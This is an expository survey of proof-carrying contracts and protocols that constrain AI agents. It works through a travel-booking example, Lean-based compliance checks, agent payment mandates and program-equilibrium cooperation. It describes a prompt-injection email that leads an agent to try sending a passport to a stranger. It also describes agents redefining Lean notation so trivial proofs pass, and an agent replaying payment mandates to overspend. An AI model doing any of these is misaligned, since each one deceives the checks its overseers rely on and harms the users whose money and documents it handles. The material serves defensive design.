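Let *C*(*s*) mean that the clauses hold in state *s*. In symbols, *C*(*s*) is

*spent* ≤ 2,000, and *recipients* ⊆ {consulate}, and *rating*(*h*) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel *h*.

The Airlock holds the passport and an *escrow* of 300 euros, the agency's fee set aside until the work is complete. The escrow is separate from the travel budget. The goal is a confirmed booking for each of the three nights and a granted visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or the goal is not met within 30 days, the Airlock returns the escrow to the family.

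No formula defines a good hotel, so when the family and the agency sign the contract, they agree on an *expert* to rate hotels from photos and reviews. Here the expert is a particular AI model with a particular prompt. The Airlock records each rating and returns it again for any repeat request about the same hotel and evidence, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a higher rating.

A *state* contains everything relevant to the contract that the tools would report at a given moment, such as the total committed, the bookings, the ratings and the time. The agent's *view* of a state *s*, written View(*s*), is the part the agent can see. In the travel contract, the agent can see all the task's records but not the contents of the passport.

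Each tool also has a *model*, which describes what a call can do. *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* might pass through state *s*′. The model has to include states partway through the call, failures, and changes that the tool doesn't cause, such as the passing of time or a hotel's cancellation. It can also include states that never occur in practice.

### What the agent has to prove

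A call with input *i* is *admissible* in state *s*, written *A*(*i*, *s*), if two things are true:

- there is at least one *s*′ with *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′);
- for every *s*′, if *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) then *C*(*s*′).

In other words, the model covers the call, and every effect in the model keeps the clauses. If the agent's view is *v*, its obligation is to prove that

for every active state *s*, if View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*), then *A*(*i*, *s*).

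A state is active if the contract has started but not ended. The obligation therefore covers every compliant state that the agent can't rule out from what it sees.

The model must cover the call because it might list no states for some unusual input. "Every listed state keeps the clauses" is true of an empty list, so without this requirement the Airlock would run a call whose effects nobody had described.

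The view matters because the agent may have to allow for facts it can't see. Suppose the contract showed the agent only that it had committed somewhere between 900 and 1,000 euros. A room at 1,050 euros would fit the budget if the true total were 900, but not if it were 1,000, because the new total would be 2,050. The agent would have to find a cheaper room or get a better view of the accounts.

The Airlock writes the obligation itself, using the definitions that the parties signed, so that the agent cannot prove an easier statement that only looks like the right one. In Lean, the proof assistant that Ciliberto and colleagues use, a user can define new notation, so a line of text may not mean what it appears to say. If an agent redefined the obligation as "True", any trivial proof would pass. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already exploited changes of notation like this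 in a system that accepted Lean proofs. The Airlock can avoid the problem by constructing the obligation directly in the internal language of Lean's *kernel*, the small part of the program that checks proofs, where the agent's notation has no effect.

### Arranging the trip

In Ciliberto and colleagues' example session, the agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The table follows that session but adds an invented request for a 1,200-euro room and fills in the prices of the last two nights.

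| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, night 1, 260 euros | Refused | The hotel has no recorded rating |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere, twice | Runs | The rating is 5 both times |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | Runs | The rating is 8 |
| Book Hotel Aurora, night 1, 900 euros | Runs | 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000, and 8 ≥ 7 |
| Book Hotel Aurora, night 2, 1,200 euros | Refused | 900 + 1,200 = 2,100 |
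| Book Hotel Aurora, nights 2 and 3, 500 euros each | Both run | The total is 1,900 |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | Refused | The recipient is not the consulate |
| Release the escrow | Refused | The visa is still pending |
| Send the passport to the consulate | Runs | The consulate is the approved recipient |
| Release the escrow, after the consulate grants the visa | Runs | The agent can prove the goal |

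The proof for the 900-euro booking covers each state in the tool's model. Either the Airlock's records stay as they were, or they show a new booking at Hotel Aurora and a commitment of 900 euros. (The amount is a cap that includes fees, so the hotel can't add more.) If the records are unchanged, the clauses hold because they held before. If the booking goes ahead, the total is 900 euros, the passport hasn't been sent anywhere, and the hotel's rating is 8, so all three clauses hold in both cases. Lean can find a proof this simple automatically.

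For the 1,200-euro room, one state in the model has a total of 2,100 euros, so the obligation is false and no proof exists. The clauses have to hold in every state in the model, even though the hotel might be full and never charge anything.

The email about the passport is a prompt injection, and the agent acts on it. The Airlock refuses the call because the model of the sending tool includes a state in which the stranger has the passport. The model has to include that state even if the message might bounce, since a failed delivery doesn't undo a disclosure that has already happened. The Airlock doesn't detect the injection, just as it didn't detect the commission. The agent also can't copy the passport into another message, because it never receives the file's contents.

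The escrow release uses the coverage requirement differently. Ciliberto and colleagues take an ordinary payment tool and restrict its model to list no states unless the goal holds. The agent therefore has to prove that the trip is complete in order to prove that the model covers the call. Once it does, the Airlock pays the agency 300 euros, and the family can't withhold the money. The agent doesn't have to prove that the payment itself keeps the clauses, because the parties establish that once, before the contract starts.

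### Proofs about a changing world

A proof takes time to write and check, and the facts behind it can change in the meantime. The Airlock deals with this through a *control step*, an operation it repeatedly runs on its own while the agent is working. Each control step reads the state and then waits briefly, corrects a problem, or ends the contract in the agreed way.

Another of Ciliberto and colleagues' examples shows why waiting is not always safe. A company lets an agent run cloud-computing jobs on a fixed budget. Take some invented numbers: the budget is 1,000 euros, the jobs cost up to 10 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes. A clause that only capped the bill at 1,000 would be useless, because the jobs would go on charging while the Airlock was shutting them down. The clause must keep enough money in reserve to stop:

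*bill* + 50 ≤ 1,000.

If the bill is 900 euros, the control step can wait another minute, since the bill can only reach 910, and 910 + 50 = 960. If the bill is 945, waiting could take it to 955, and 955 + 50 = 1,005. The control step therefore stops the jobs immediately, and the final bill is at most 995 euros.

Now suppose the agent wants to buy some storage for 30 euros while the jobs are running. The bill was 900 euros when the agent last looked, but it will be higher by the time the Airlock has checked the proof. The agent therefore names a number *n* of control steps and proves that its call will be admissible after any number of them up to *n*. Write *s* →ₙ *s*′ if at most *n* control steps can lead from *s* to *s*′ without ending the contract. The *delayed obligation* is

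for all active states *s* and *s*′, if View(*s*) = *v*, *C*(*s*) and *s* →ₙ *s*′, then *A*(*i*, *s*′).

If each control step takes a minute and *n* is 2, the bill may have risen to 920 euros before the purchase. The clause still holds, because 920 + 30 + 50 = 1,000. If *n* is 3, the sum could be 1,010, so the proof fails. With a larger *n*, the agent has more time but must allow for more change.

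The Airlock runs the call only if at most *n* control steps have passed since the view that the proof uses. It also checks that no other call by the agent has run since then, and it accepts each proof only once. Without these checks, the agent could use a valid proof that one 900-euro booking fits the budget to make three bookings, for a total of 2,700 euros.

### The compliance theorem

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every instant from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The theorem needs four assumptions:

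1. **Sound checking.** If the proof checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true.
2. **Coverage.** The model of each tool, and of the control step, includes every state that the real operation can pass through. Write *E*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) if the operation can really lead from *s* to *s*′. Then *E*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) must imply *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) wherever the model covers the call.
3. **Correct start and control.** The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. When it runs from such a state later, it passes only through states that satisfy them.
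4. **Correct execution.** The Airlock runs one operation at a time, reads the state after each, and runs a call only with a valid proof of that call's own obligation.

The argument is an induction over the operations, as it was for alignment contracts. The contract starts in a compliant state by assumption 3. Suppose the clauses have held until a later operation begins. If that operation is a control step, its model includes every state that really occurs, by assumption 2, and every state in the model satisfies the clauses, by assumption 3. The clauses therefore hold throughout the step.

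If the operation is a tool call, then by assumption 4 the checker accepted a proof of its delayed obligation, and by assumption 1 the obligation is true. Only control steps, and at most *n* of them, have run since the agent's view, so the obligation covers the state in which the call begins, and the call is admissible there. By assumption 2, everything that happens during the call is in the model, and every state in the model keeps the clauses. When the call ends, the next operation begins in a compliant state, and the argument repeats.

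This theorem guarantees that each call passed a test before it ran and that the clauses hold during the call, even if the call never finishes. In Ye and Tan's tests, the monitor could stop an agent only after a call had put it over budget. Here the tool's model would have to include the full amount that call would use, so the Airlock would refuse it.

Each assumption can fail, but coverage is the most likely to fail unexpectedly. If the booking service can charge a fee that its model leaves out, the induction fails at the step from the real effects to the modelled ones. The Airlock can reduce the risk from a faulty checker by requiring several independent checkers to accept the same obligation, since a false statement then gets through only if all of them are wrong. No similar remedy exists for a missing effect, because every checker would work from the same incomplete model.

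The four assumptions don't require the agent to be honest or competent. But the agent could invalidate the coverage assumption by changing things without going through the Airlock, so the Airlock has to isolate the agent. The theorem is about the state that the tools report, but a further theorem extends the guarantee to real money and real documents if those reports stay true and the clauses express the protection that the parties wanted.

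Ciliberto and colleagues have written their definitions and proofs in Lean, which checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so an error in the reasoning is unlikely. But Lean can't check whether a hotel's booking system satisfies those assumptions.

### How the contract ends

A second theorem covers the end of the contract. Under the same four assumptions, a contract in the standard form, such as the travel contract, ends in at most one of three ways:

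- **Void.** The conditions for starting were not met, for instance because the escrow never arrived. The agent makes no calls at all.
- **Settled.** The agreed payment procedure ran, and the goal held when it began.
- **Terminated.** The agreed termination procedure ran, after a control step found a reason for it, such as a refused visa or an approaching deadline.

The proof depends on a status label that the Airlock keeps. Only the control step and the payment tool can change the label, and once it is "settled" or "terminated", the Airlock runs nothing else. The agency therefore can't collect its fee after the family has received a refund. The agent has to prove the goal to collect the fee, for the reason given in the description of the escrow.

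The words "at most one" allow a contract that never ends. To prevent this, the parties add a deadline clause, which requires the time to be at most day 30 while the contract is active. The compliance theorem applies to this clause as to any other, so the settlement or the termination must begin by day 30. The agent therefore can't start a call that might still be running after the deadline. The booking tool also needs its own time limit, because a model that let a booking take forever would include states beyond day 30, and no proof of compliance could succeed.

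None of this guarantees that the family gets a trip. Delivery is a liveness property, and the Airlock, like Schneider's monitors, can only prevent violations. An agent doesn't break any clause if it looks for proofs and never finds one. Even a payment to the agency that the Airlock has authorised can fail if the payment service doesn't complete the transfer.

An agent can also comply at every step and still become unable to reach its goal. Suppose it books the first two nights at 900 euros each. Both bookings keep the clauses, but only 200 euros remain for the third night, and there may be no suitable hotel at that price. The obligation covers only the current call, not whether the agent can still reach the goal afterwards. When the contract expires, the family gets back the 300 euros in escrow, but it may still owe the hotels 1,800 euros for a trip it can't take.

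SOTERIA checks a whole plan in advance, which suits this problem better. The family could also add a clause that the remaining money must always be enough to book suitable rooms for the remaining nights, at prices the hotels have promised to hold. The Airlock would then refuse the second 900-euro booking if no suitable third room costs 200 euros or less.

### Would a policy engine do as well?

A *policy engine*, such as Progent or FORGE, uses a fixed rule to decide whether each call may run. To keep the family within 2,000 euros, the rule might cap each night at 600 euros, since 3 × 600 = 1,800. This rule is safe, but it would refuse the trip in the table, where the first night costs 900 euros and the other two 500 each. That trip's total of 1,900 euros is within the budget, and the Airlock allows it.

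Ciliberto and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If a rule decides based on the agent's view and never allows an inadmissible call, then the obligation of every call it allows is true. The obligation is therefore the most permissive safe rule possible, given the view and the tool models. If a contract's obligations are undecidable, every safe policy engine must refuse some calls that the Airlock would allow with a proof.

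This result doesn't show that a policy engine would do worse on the travel contract. All three clauses need only arithmetic and a few look-ups, so a rule that kept a running total, as David and colleagues' contracts already do, could allow exactly the same calls. Someone would have to work out that rule correctly from the clauses and the tool models. The Airlock saves this work by deriving the obligation automatically, although the rule is not hard to write for a budget and a list of recipients.

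Proofs are more useful when checking an action requires a search, as with the hotel discounts in the first section. To enforce the clause about keeping enough money for the remaining nights, a policy engine might have to search through combinations of rooms before every booking. An agent that has already found an itinerary within budget can submit it as the proof.

The two methods can also work together. If somebody proves once that the 600-euro rule is safe, every call that the rule allows gets a proof automatically, because the agent only has to evaluate the rule and cite the general result. It needs a separate proof only for exceptions, such as the 900-euro night.

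We don't know how often agents would benefit from this extra freedom. Ciliberto and colleagues don't evaluate the system in practical use, and the proofs in their travel session are schematic. They leave open whether agents can find the proofs in time and at an acceptable cost, and whether people can write clauses that match their intent.

### Financial rules in Lean

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a similar check for AI agents in finance. Harmonic's AI model Aristotle translates a bank's or broker's written policies into Lean in advance. The system then treats every action an agent proposes as a mathematical conjecture, and the action runs only if Lean's kernel confirms that it satisfies the translated rules.

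Suppose a policy forbids orders that exceed the client's remaining credit. If a client has $50,000 of credit left and an agent proposes a $60,000 order, the conjecture to prove is 60,000 ≤ 50,000, which is false, so the order doesn't run. A classifier trained to recognise suspicious orders might let this one through. Rashie considers classifiers and format checks inadequate for financial regulations that depend on several quantities at once.

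Rashie claims that the system provides "cryptographic-level compliance certainty at microsecond latency" and directly satisfies rules of several US financial regulators. The claim of certainty is too strong. A valid proof shows only that the order satisfies the Lean version of the policy, and, as with FORGE's translations from English, nothing guarantees that the translation is correct. If it leaves out an exception, the system will enforce the wrong rule. The speed is plausible for checking a short proof against rules translated beforehand, but not for finding a difficult proof.

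Ciliberto and colleagues point to another gap. Rashie's system checks an action before it runs, but the proposal doesn't develop an argument about the states the action can lead to while it is under way. Suppose the agent sends two orders for 30,000 dollars in quick succession. Each is within the 50,000 dollars of credit, but together they exceed it. If the broker's records show the first order only after it has gone through, both can pass the check. In a proof-carrying contract, the model of the ordering tool would have to include the period between sending the first order and receiving confirmation. The parties could then keep the clause true only by counting the first 30,000 dollars as spent before sending the order, which would leave the second order without a proof.

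## How could two agents that do not trust each other rely on a contract?

The family and the travel agency can rely on their contract only if each can check facts that a proof about a hotel booking doesn't cover. The family needs to know that the agent it is dealing with works for the agency. Both sides need to know that they signed the same text, and that the program enforcing it is the real Airlock, not an imitation controlled by the other side. Companies are writing standards for identity and payment, but most of the steps in between exist only as research proposals.

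### Whom each agent represents

The basic tool is the *digital signature*. A signer has a secret key and a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce a signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key approved exactly this message. It doesn't show who that was, so someone both sides trust has to certify whose key it is, as Charlie did for Alice in Appel and Felten's example.

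Many agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google announced in 2025. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its identity, address and abilities. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) note in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that version 1.0 added signed cards to prevent impersonation. If the family trusts the certificate for the agency's key, a signed card shows that the agency vouches for the agent. The card doesn't show that the agency allowed the agent to accept a 300-euro fee. Proving that requires a second credential, in which the principal signs a statement of what the agent may do.

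In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops standards for signing in, announced work on credentials of this kind. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that one aim is to let a service confirm that an agent is acting for a specific user within defined limits. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the authentication group, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group.

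Sierra and Meta are writing another standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners including Walmart, Shopify and Stripe. According to *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026), an agent can check stock or a returns policy as a guest, and a customer can sign in to give it read-only or write access. This gives the customer much less precise control than a limit on the payee, amount and date. The first version is due in October 2026. Support for payments will come later. Stripe and Shopify have also joined a rival protocol run by Visa, so an agent may need several kinds of credential.

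### Negotiating the terms

A2A carries messages between agents but doesn't control whether a negotiation is fair or efficient. Albayaydh and Zhao wrote rules for two kinds of negotiation and built a program that checks each message before the other agent receives it. In bargaining, for example, every offer must have the next turn number, and nobody can change the deadline. The program sends back any message that breaks a rule. If a message follows the rules but looks like a mistake, the program delivers it with a warning. Like Concordat's protocols, these rules cover the form of the exchange and leave the strategy to the agents.

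In the bargaining test, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent got 2 points per unit of A and 1 per unit of B, and the second agent's values were the reverse. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 150 points, for a total of 300. If each takes all of the good it values more, the total is 400. *Efficiency* is the total as a share of 400, so an even split scores 75%.

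Albayaydh and Zhao ran each version 30 times with two small language models. The efficiency figures cover only the runs that ended in agreement.

| Model | Version | Runs with agreement | Average efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules | 100% | 76% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules and checking | 100% | 78% | 8 points |
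| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76% | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Rules | 100% | 84% | 7 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Rules and checking | 100% | 83% | 6 points |

With the rules alone, every run ended in agreement, so the checking could not raise the agreement rate. Checking made the smaller model's results more consistent, but the change for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be due to chance. The benefit of the rules is also smaller than it looks, because two of the smaller model's three conversations scored as failures had ended in agreement, which the scoring software missed. Most agents stayed fairly close to an even split and gave up much of the possible gain.

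The second test was a sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder first sends a *commitment*, which is a hash of its bid and a random number, and later reveals the bid and the number. The commitment hides the bid and prevents the bidder from changing it after seeing the other bids.

The three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy in such an auction. If the others bid truthfully, the agent that values the item at 90 pays 65 whether it bids 70 or 90, and if it bids below 65, it loses an item worth 25 more to it than the price. That agent won all 30 runs with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The checking program can't correct an untruthful bid because it can't determine what the item is worth to the agent.

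In a third test, three agents had to divide five tasks, and they reached agreement in one of 24 runs. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this partly to a fault in their set-up. They tested two small models from the same family, so their results don't show how stronger agents from different companies would negotiate.

### Signing one text and checking the monitor

Once the agents have settled the terms, both parties sign the same formal contract, for example by each signing a hash of the text. Finding two different texts with the same hash is infeasible in practice. Two valid signatures on one hash therefore show that both parties approved the same clauses, tool models and hotel-rating expert, though not that either party understood them.

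The parties also need to know what will enforce the contract. The Airlock may run on the agency's computer, or on one that belongs to a company the family has never heard of. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that both parties verify it by *remote attestation*, which is signed evidence from hardware about which software a remote machine is running. A typical exchange would work as follows:

1. The Airlock's source code is public. The family, or an expert it trusts, examines the code, builds the program and computes its hash.
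2. The family's agent sends a new random number to the machine that hosts the Airlock.
3. The machine's processor computes the hash of the software it has loaded into a protected area. It signs a report containing that hash, the random number, the hash of the contract and a public key for this copy of the Airlock. The signing key is one that the chip's manufacturer certifies.
4. The family's agent checks the manufacturer's certificate and the signature, and compares the random number and both hashes with its own.

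The agency does the same. If everything matches, a genuine chip is running exactly the program that both sides examined. The random number stops the host from sending an old report. The contract's hash and the public key tie the agreement to this copy of the Airlock, so the host can't show the family a genuine Airlock and then connect their agent to a different program.

The parties therefore don't have to trust whoever runs the machine, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the hardware, which attackers have sometimes broken. Attestation also doesn't show that the program is free of bugs or that the hotel's booking system reports prices correctly. It provides no information about the agency's agent, but the guarantee doesn't require that information.

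The family then places the passport and the 300-euro escrow in the Airlock's custody. Before its agent starts work, the agency can check the Airlock's records to confirm that the money is there. The Airlock does not take over contracts that are already running, because it couldn't guarantee what happened earlier. After the handover, the proofs and the escrow work as in the previous section.

### Payment mandates

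The hotels are strangers too. Hotel Aurora receives a booking from software that offers to spend somebody else's money, so it needs evidence that the family agreed. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 for this purpose. The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of signed authorisation:

- A *Checkout Mandate* shows the hotel that the agent may make this purchase.
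- A *Payment Mandate* shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for it.

The hotel first signs an offer that states the room and the price. Both mandates then contain the hash of that offer, so nobody can use an authorisation for a 500-euro room at Hotel Aurora to pay for something else. In UCP, a checkout standard that AP2 works with, the Checkout Mandate must include the whole signed offer, so the signature on the mandate also covers the hotel's signature.

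If a family member is present, they see and approve the final booking on a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software because a language model might misdescribe the purchase. If nobody is present, the family signs an *open* mandate in advance. It contains the agent's public key and conditions such as one night on a given date for at most 900 euros. When the agent finds a room, it signs a *closed* mandate for that booking with its own key. The hotel and the payment companies check that the booking meets the family's conditions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds that a seller who isn't sure what the user wants can bring them back to confirm.

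AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to do all the checking. But the specification also tells the agent not to present another open mandate before receiving a rejection for the previous one, and a dishonest agent can ignore this. It could show the 900-euro mandate to three hotels that don't know about each other's bookings, and spend 2,700 euros. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a security requirement that mandate verifiers also reject replays and enforce cumulative limits.

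Aviv and colleagues' main finding is that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. The signatures protect the mandate once somebody has signed it, but not the catalogue pages, tool results and messages that led the agent to choose the purchase. If an attacker manipulates those, the agent can produce a properly signed mandate for the wrong room. Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats, rated eight of them as high risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their own test system.

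A transaction can also go wrong even though every participant follows the protocol. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, examined AP2 and three other protocols with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a protocol has a given property for any number of simultaneous sessions. It assumes an attacker who can intercept, alter and repeat messages. Many of the properties have the form

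if Effect(*c*) happens at time *i*, then Requirement(*c*) happened at some earlier time *j* < *i*,

where *c* stands for the details of one transaction. For example, if a seller delivers a service, somebody must already have paid for that same service. When the proof fails, Tamarin can often produce a sequence of steps that breaks the property.

In 86 such checks on the four protocols, Jiang and colleagues reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and found 40 new inconsistencies. For each violation they kept, they added the missing condition to the model and proved that the property then held. They confirmed ten representative findings with code or with the protocols' own software and data formats. The other findings concern the specifications as modelled and may not be attacks on working products.

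### How widely agents use mandates

AP2 is at an early stage. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups will develop it further, and 0.2 is still a pre-release version number, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because they found no complete public deployment. Version 0.2 also leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope. It could cover the booking at Hotel Aurora, but it has no rules for the family's agent to pass a mandate on to the agency's agent.

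Related systems are already handling real purchases. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to record what a user has authorised, and The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live transaction in which an agent used it to buy a cup of coffee. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* quotes Mastercard's chief executive as saying that the volume of agent payments was not yet significant. However, Jiang and colleagues cite x402's reported total of more than 75 million transactions in 30 days. x402 is a protocol that lets a website charge an agent for access to a page or service.

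Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that 67% of consumers surveyed by the identity company Okta said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without a review. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200.

### Records and disputes

If the hotel later denies the booking, the family can present the mandates and the signed receipts. Anyone can recompute the hashes to confirm that the offer, the authorisation and the payment belong together. This shows what each party signed, but AP2 leaves others to decide who wins the dispute and how long to keep the documents.

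The Airlock keeps a more detailed log that both parties can read, with every state it observed and every call it accepted, along with the proof. To show that nobody has altered a log of this kind, its keeper can link the entries with hashes:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *entry*ₙ).

If somebody changes the fifth entry, *h*₅ changes, and so does every later hash. A party that saved the latest hash will notice the change. The log is *tamper-evident*, which means people can detect a change even if they can't prevent it.

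*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for AI outputs that come with a proof. For example, an accountant might use an AI model to calculate a client's tax. An independent program, the *validator*, checks a proof that the result follows from the client's documents and the published tax rules. Before filing the return, the accountant enters a commitment on a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The commitment covers the question, the rules, the output, the proof, the validator's version and a trusted timestamp, without revealing any of them. The accountant discloses the proof only in an audit.

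If the tax office questions the return a year later, the accountant can't substitute a better proof or claim to have used different rules. If a version of the validator turns out to be faulty, auditors can find every decision that relied on it. Avni and colleagues built examples for taxes, self-driving cars and recommendations. Their method works only for rules that a program can decide, and it doesn't establish that the client's documents are genuine or that the published rules are correct. Similarly, a log can show that the agent booked a hotel rated 8, but not that the hotel deserved that rating.

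### Programs that read each other's code

In the approaches described so far, the parties rely on a monitor outside the agents. Researchers have also studied whether two agents could rely on each other directly if each could read the other's program.

Suppose two companies' agents agree to exchange data files at the same moment. Each agent can send the real file (*cooperate*) or a worthless fake (*defect*). Receiving a real file adds 3 to a company's payoff, and sending one subtracts 1. The table gives the first company's payoff and then the second's.

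| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defect, each company gets 0, although each could have had 2 if both had cooperated. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied a version in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the text of the other before it acts. Consider this program:

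if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

If both companies submit this program, both get 2. If one company switches to another program, the other's program defects and the company that switched gets at most 0. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*. The companies don't need a court, a reputation or any prospect of meeting again.

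This equilibrium is fragile. If one company's copy has an extra space, both programs defect. Two companies that independently wrote programs with the same purpose would almost certainly fail to cooperate.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of programs' texts with a proof about their behaviour. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955.

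Take a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and write □*P* for "the system can prove *P*". Löb's theorem states that

if the system proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*.

The statement □*P* → *P* means "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". Löb's theorem shows that even a reliable system can prove this statement only when it can also prove *P*.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence *S* that is equivalent to □*S* → *P*, or "if this sentence is provable, then *P*". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.

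1. Suppose *S* is provable. Then the system proves □*S* → *P*. It also proves □*S*, because it can verify its own proofs. It therefore proves *P*. This establishes □*S* → □*P*.
2. The theorem assumes □*P* → *P*, so □*S* → *P* follows.
3. This is exactly what *S* states, so the system has now proved *S*. It can therefore also prove □*S*.
4. *P* follows from steps 2 and 3.

Let *a* mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and *b* mean "the second FairBot cooperates". The programs are designed so that *a* is true exactly when □*b* is, and *b* is true exactly when □*a* is. Let *P* be the statement "*a* and *b*".

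1. If *P* is provable, then *a* and *b* are both provable.
2. Since *b* is provable, the first FairBot cooperates. Since *a* is provable, so does the second.
3. Therefore □*P* → *P*. The argument uses only the text of the programs, so the system can carry it out.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *P*. Both FairBots find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate.

The programs can be written by different people in different languages, as long as the system can prove that each behaves in this way. FairBot also can't end up with −1, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will, and a sound system proves only true statements.

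FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 2, although it would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It therefore defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally, but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

### Proofs of limited length

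These programs are idealised because they can search through infinitely many proofs, whereas a real program has to stop somewhere. Suppose each FairBot examines only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. It would be reasonable to expect both to defect, because proving that the other program will find a proof within *k* characters seems to require describing its whole search, which would take more than *k* characters.

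Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, proved that they cooperate if *k* is large enough. Write □ₖ*P* for "*P* has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. In simplified form, and under some conditions on the proof system, the result is that

if the system proves □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all large enough *k*, then it proves *p*(*k*) for all large enough *k*.

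Here *p*(*k*) is the statement "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". The first line holds because a short enough proof of cooperation makes both programs cooperate. The theorem then gives a single proof that covers all large values of *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* only requires writing down that number, which takes roughly log *k* characters. So for large *k*, the complete proof is much shorter than *k*, and both programs find it without describing each other's search.

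In *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) considered programs that look friendlier because they cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect. These programs can do worse, since two of them will both defect if their proof-search limits are large enough. The argument is the same as before, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

Critch's theorem guarantees that a short proof exists, but not that a program can find it quickly. A program that tries every text of up to *k* characters takes time exponential in *k*.

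### Why this does not carry over to neural networks

FairBot's code contains the rule it follows, so a short proof can establish what it will do. A large language model has billions of numerical weights, and nobody knows how to derive a short proof of its choices from them, even with full access. Running the other model to see what it does doesn't always work either, because if each model predicts the other by running it, neither prediction ever finishes.

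A language model can state that it will cooperate if the other agent does, but the statement doesn't bind it the way FairBot's code binds FairBot. Companies also usually keep their models' weights secret. Even if a company published them, the other side would need attestation or similar evidence that these were the weights in use.

The companies could instead put a small program around each model and give that program control over sending the file. The program could behave like FairBot, and the other side could read it and prove things about it. But the guarantee would then come from the program, regardless of how the model inside behaved, so this arrangement would essentially be a monitor of the kind described in earlier sections.

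### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A company can prove which model produced an output without revealing the model. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For an input *x* and an output *y*, it then proves that

there are weights *w* that match the commitment, and the model with weights *w* turns *x* into *y*.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier that a statement is true but reveals nothing else. The prover translates the model's calculation into a very large set of equations, and the verifier tests random combinations of them. Unlike checking a proof in Lean, this test involves chance, but a false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

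In the travel contract, such a proof could cover the expert model that rates hotels, since a third party may run it. A proof of inference would show that Hotel Aurora's rating of 8 came from that model, with that prompt and those reviews. It would also make it possible to detect a provider that charges for a large model but runs a cheaper one.

These proofs take a long time to generate. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the time for GPT-2 to less than 25 seconds, but GPT-2 is a 2019 model whose smallest version has only about 124 million parameters. Waiting 15 minutes might be acceptable for a single hotel rating, but if an agent called its model 40 times while arranging a trip, proving every call at that speed would take 10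 hours. Attestation is much faster because the model runs at close to its normal speed, but the verifier has to trust the hardware.

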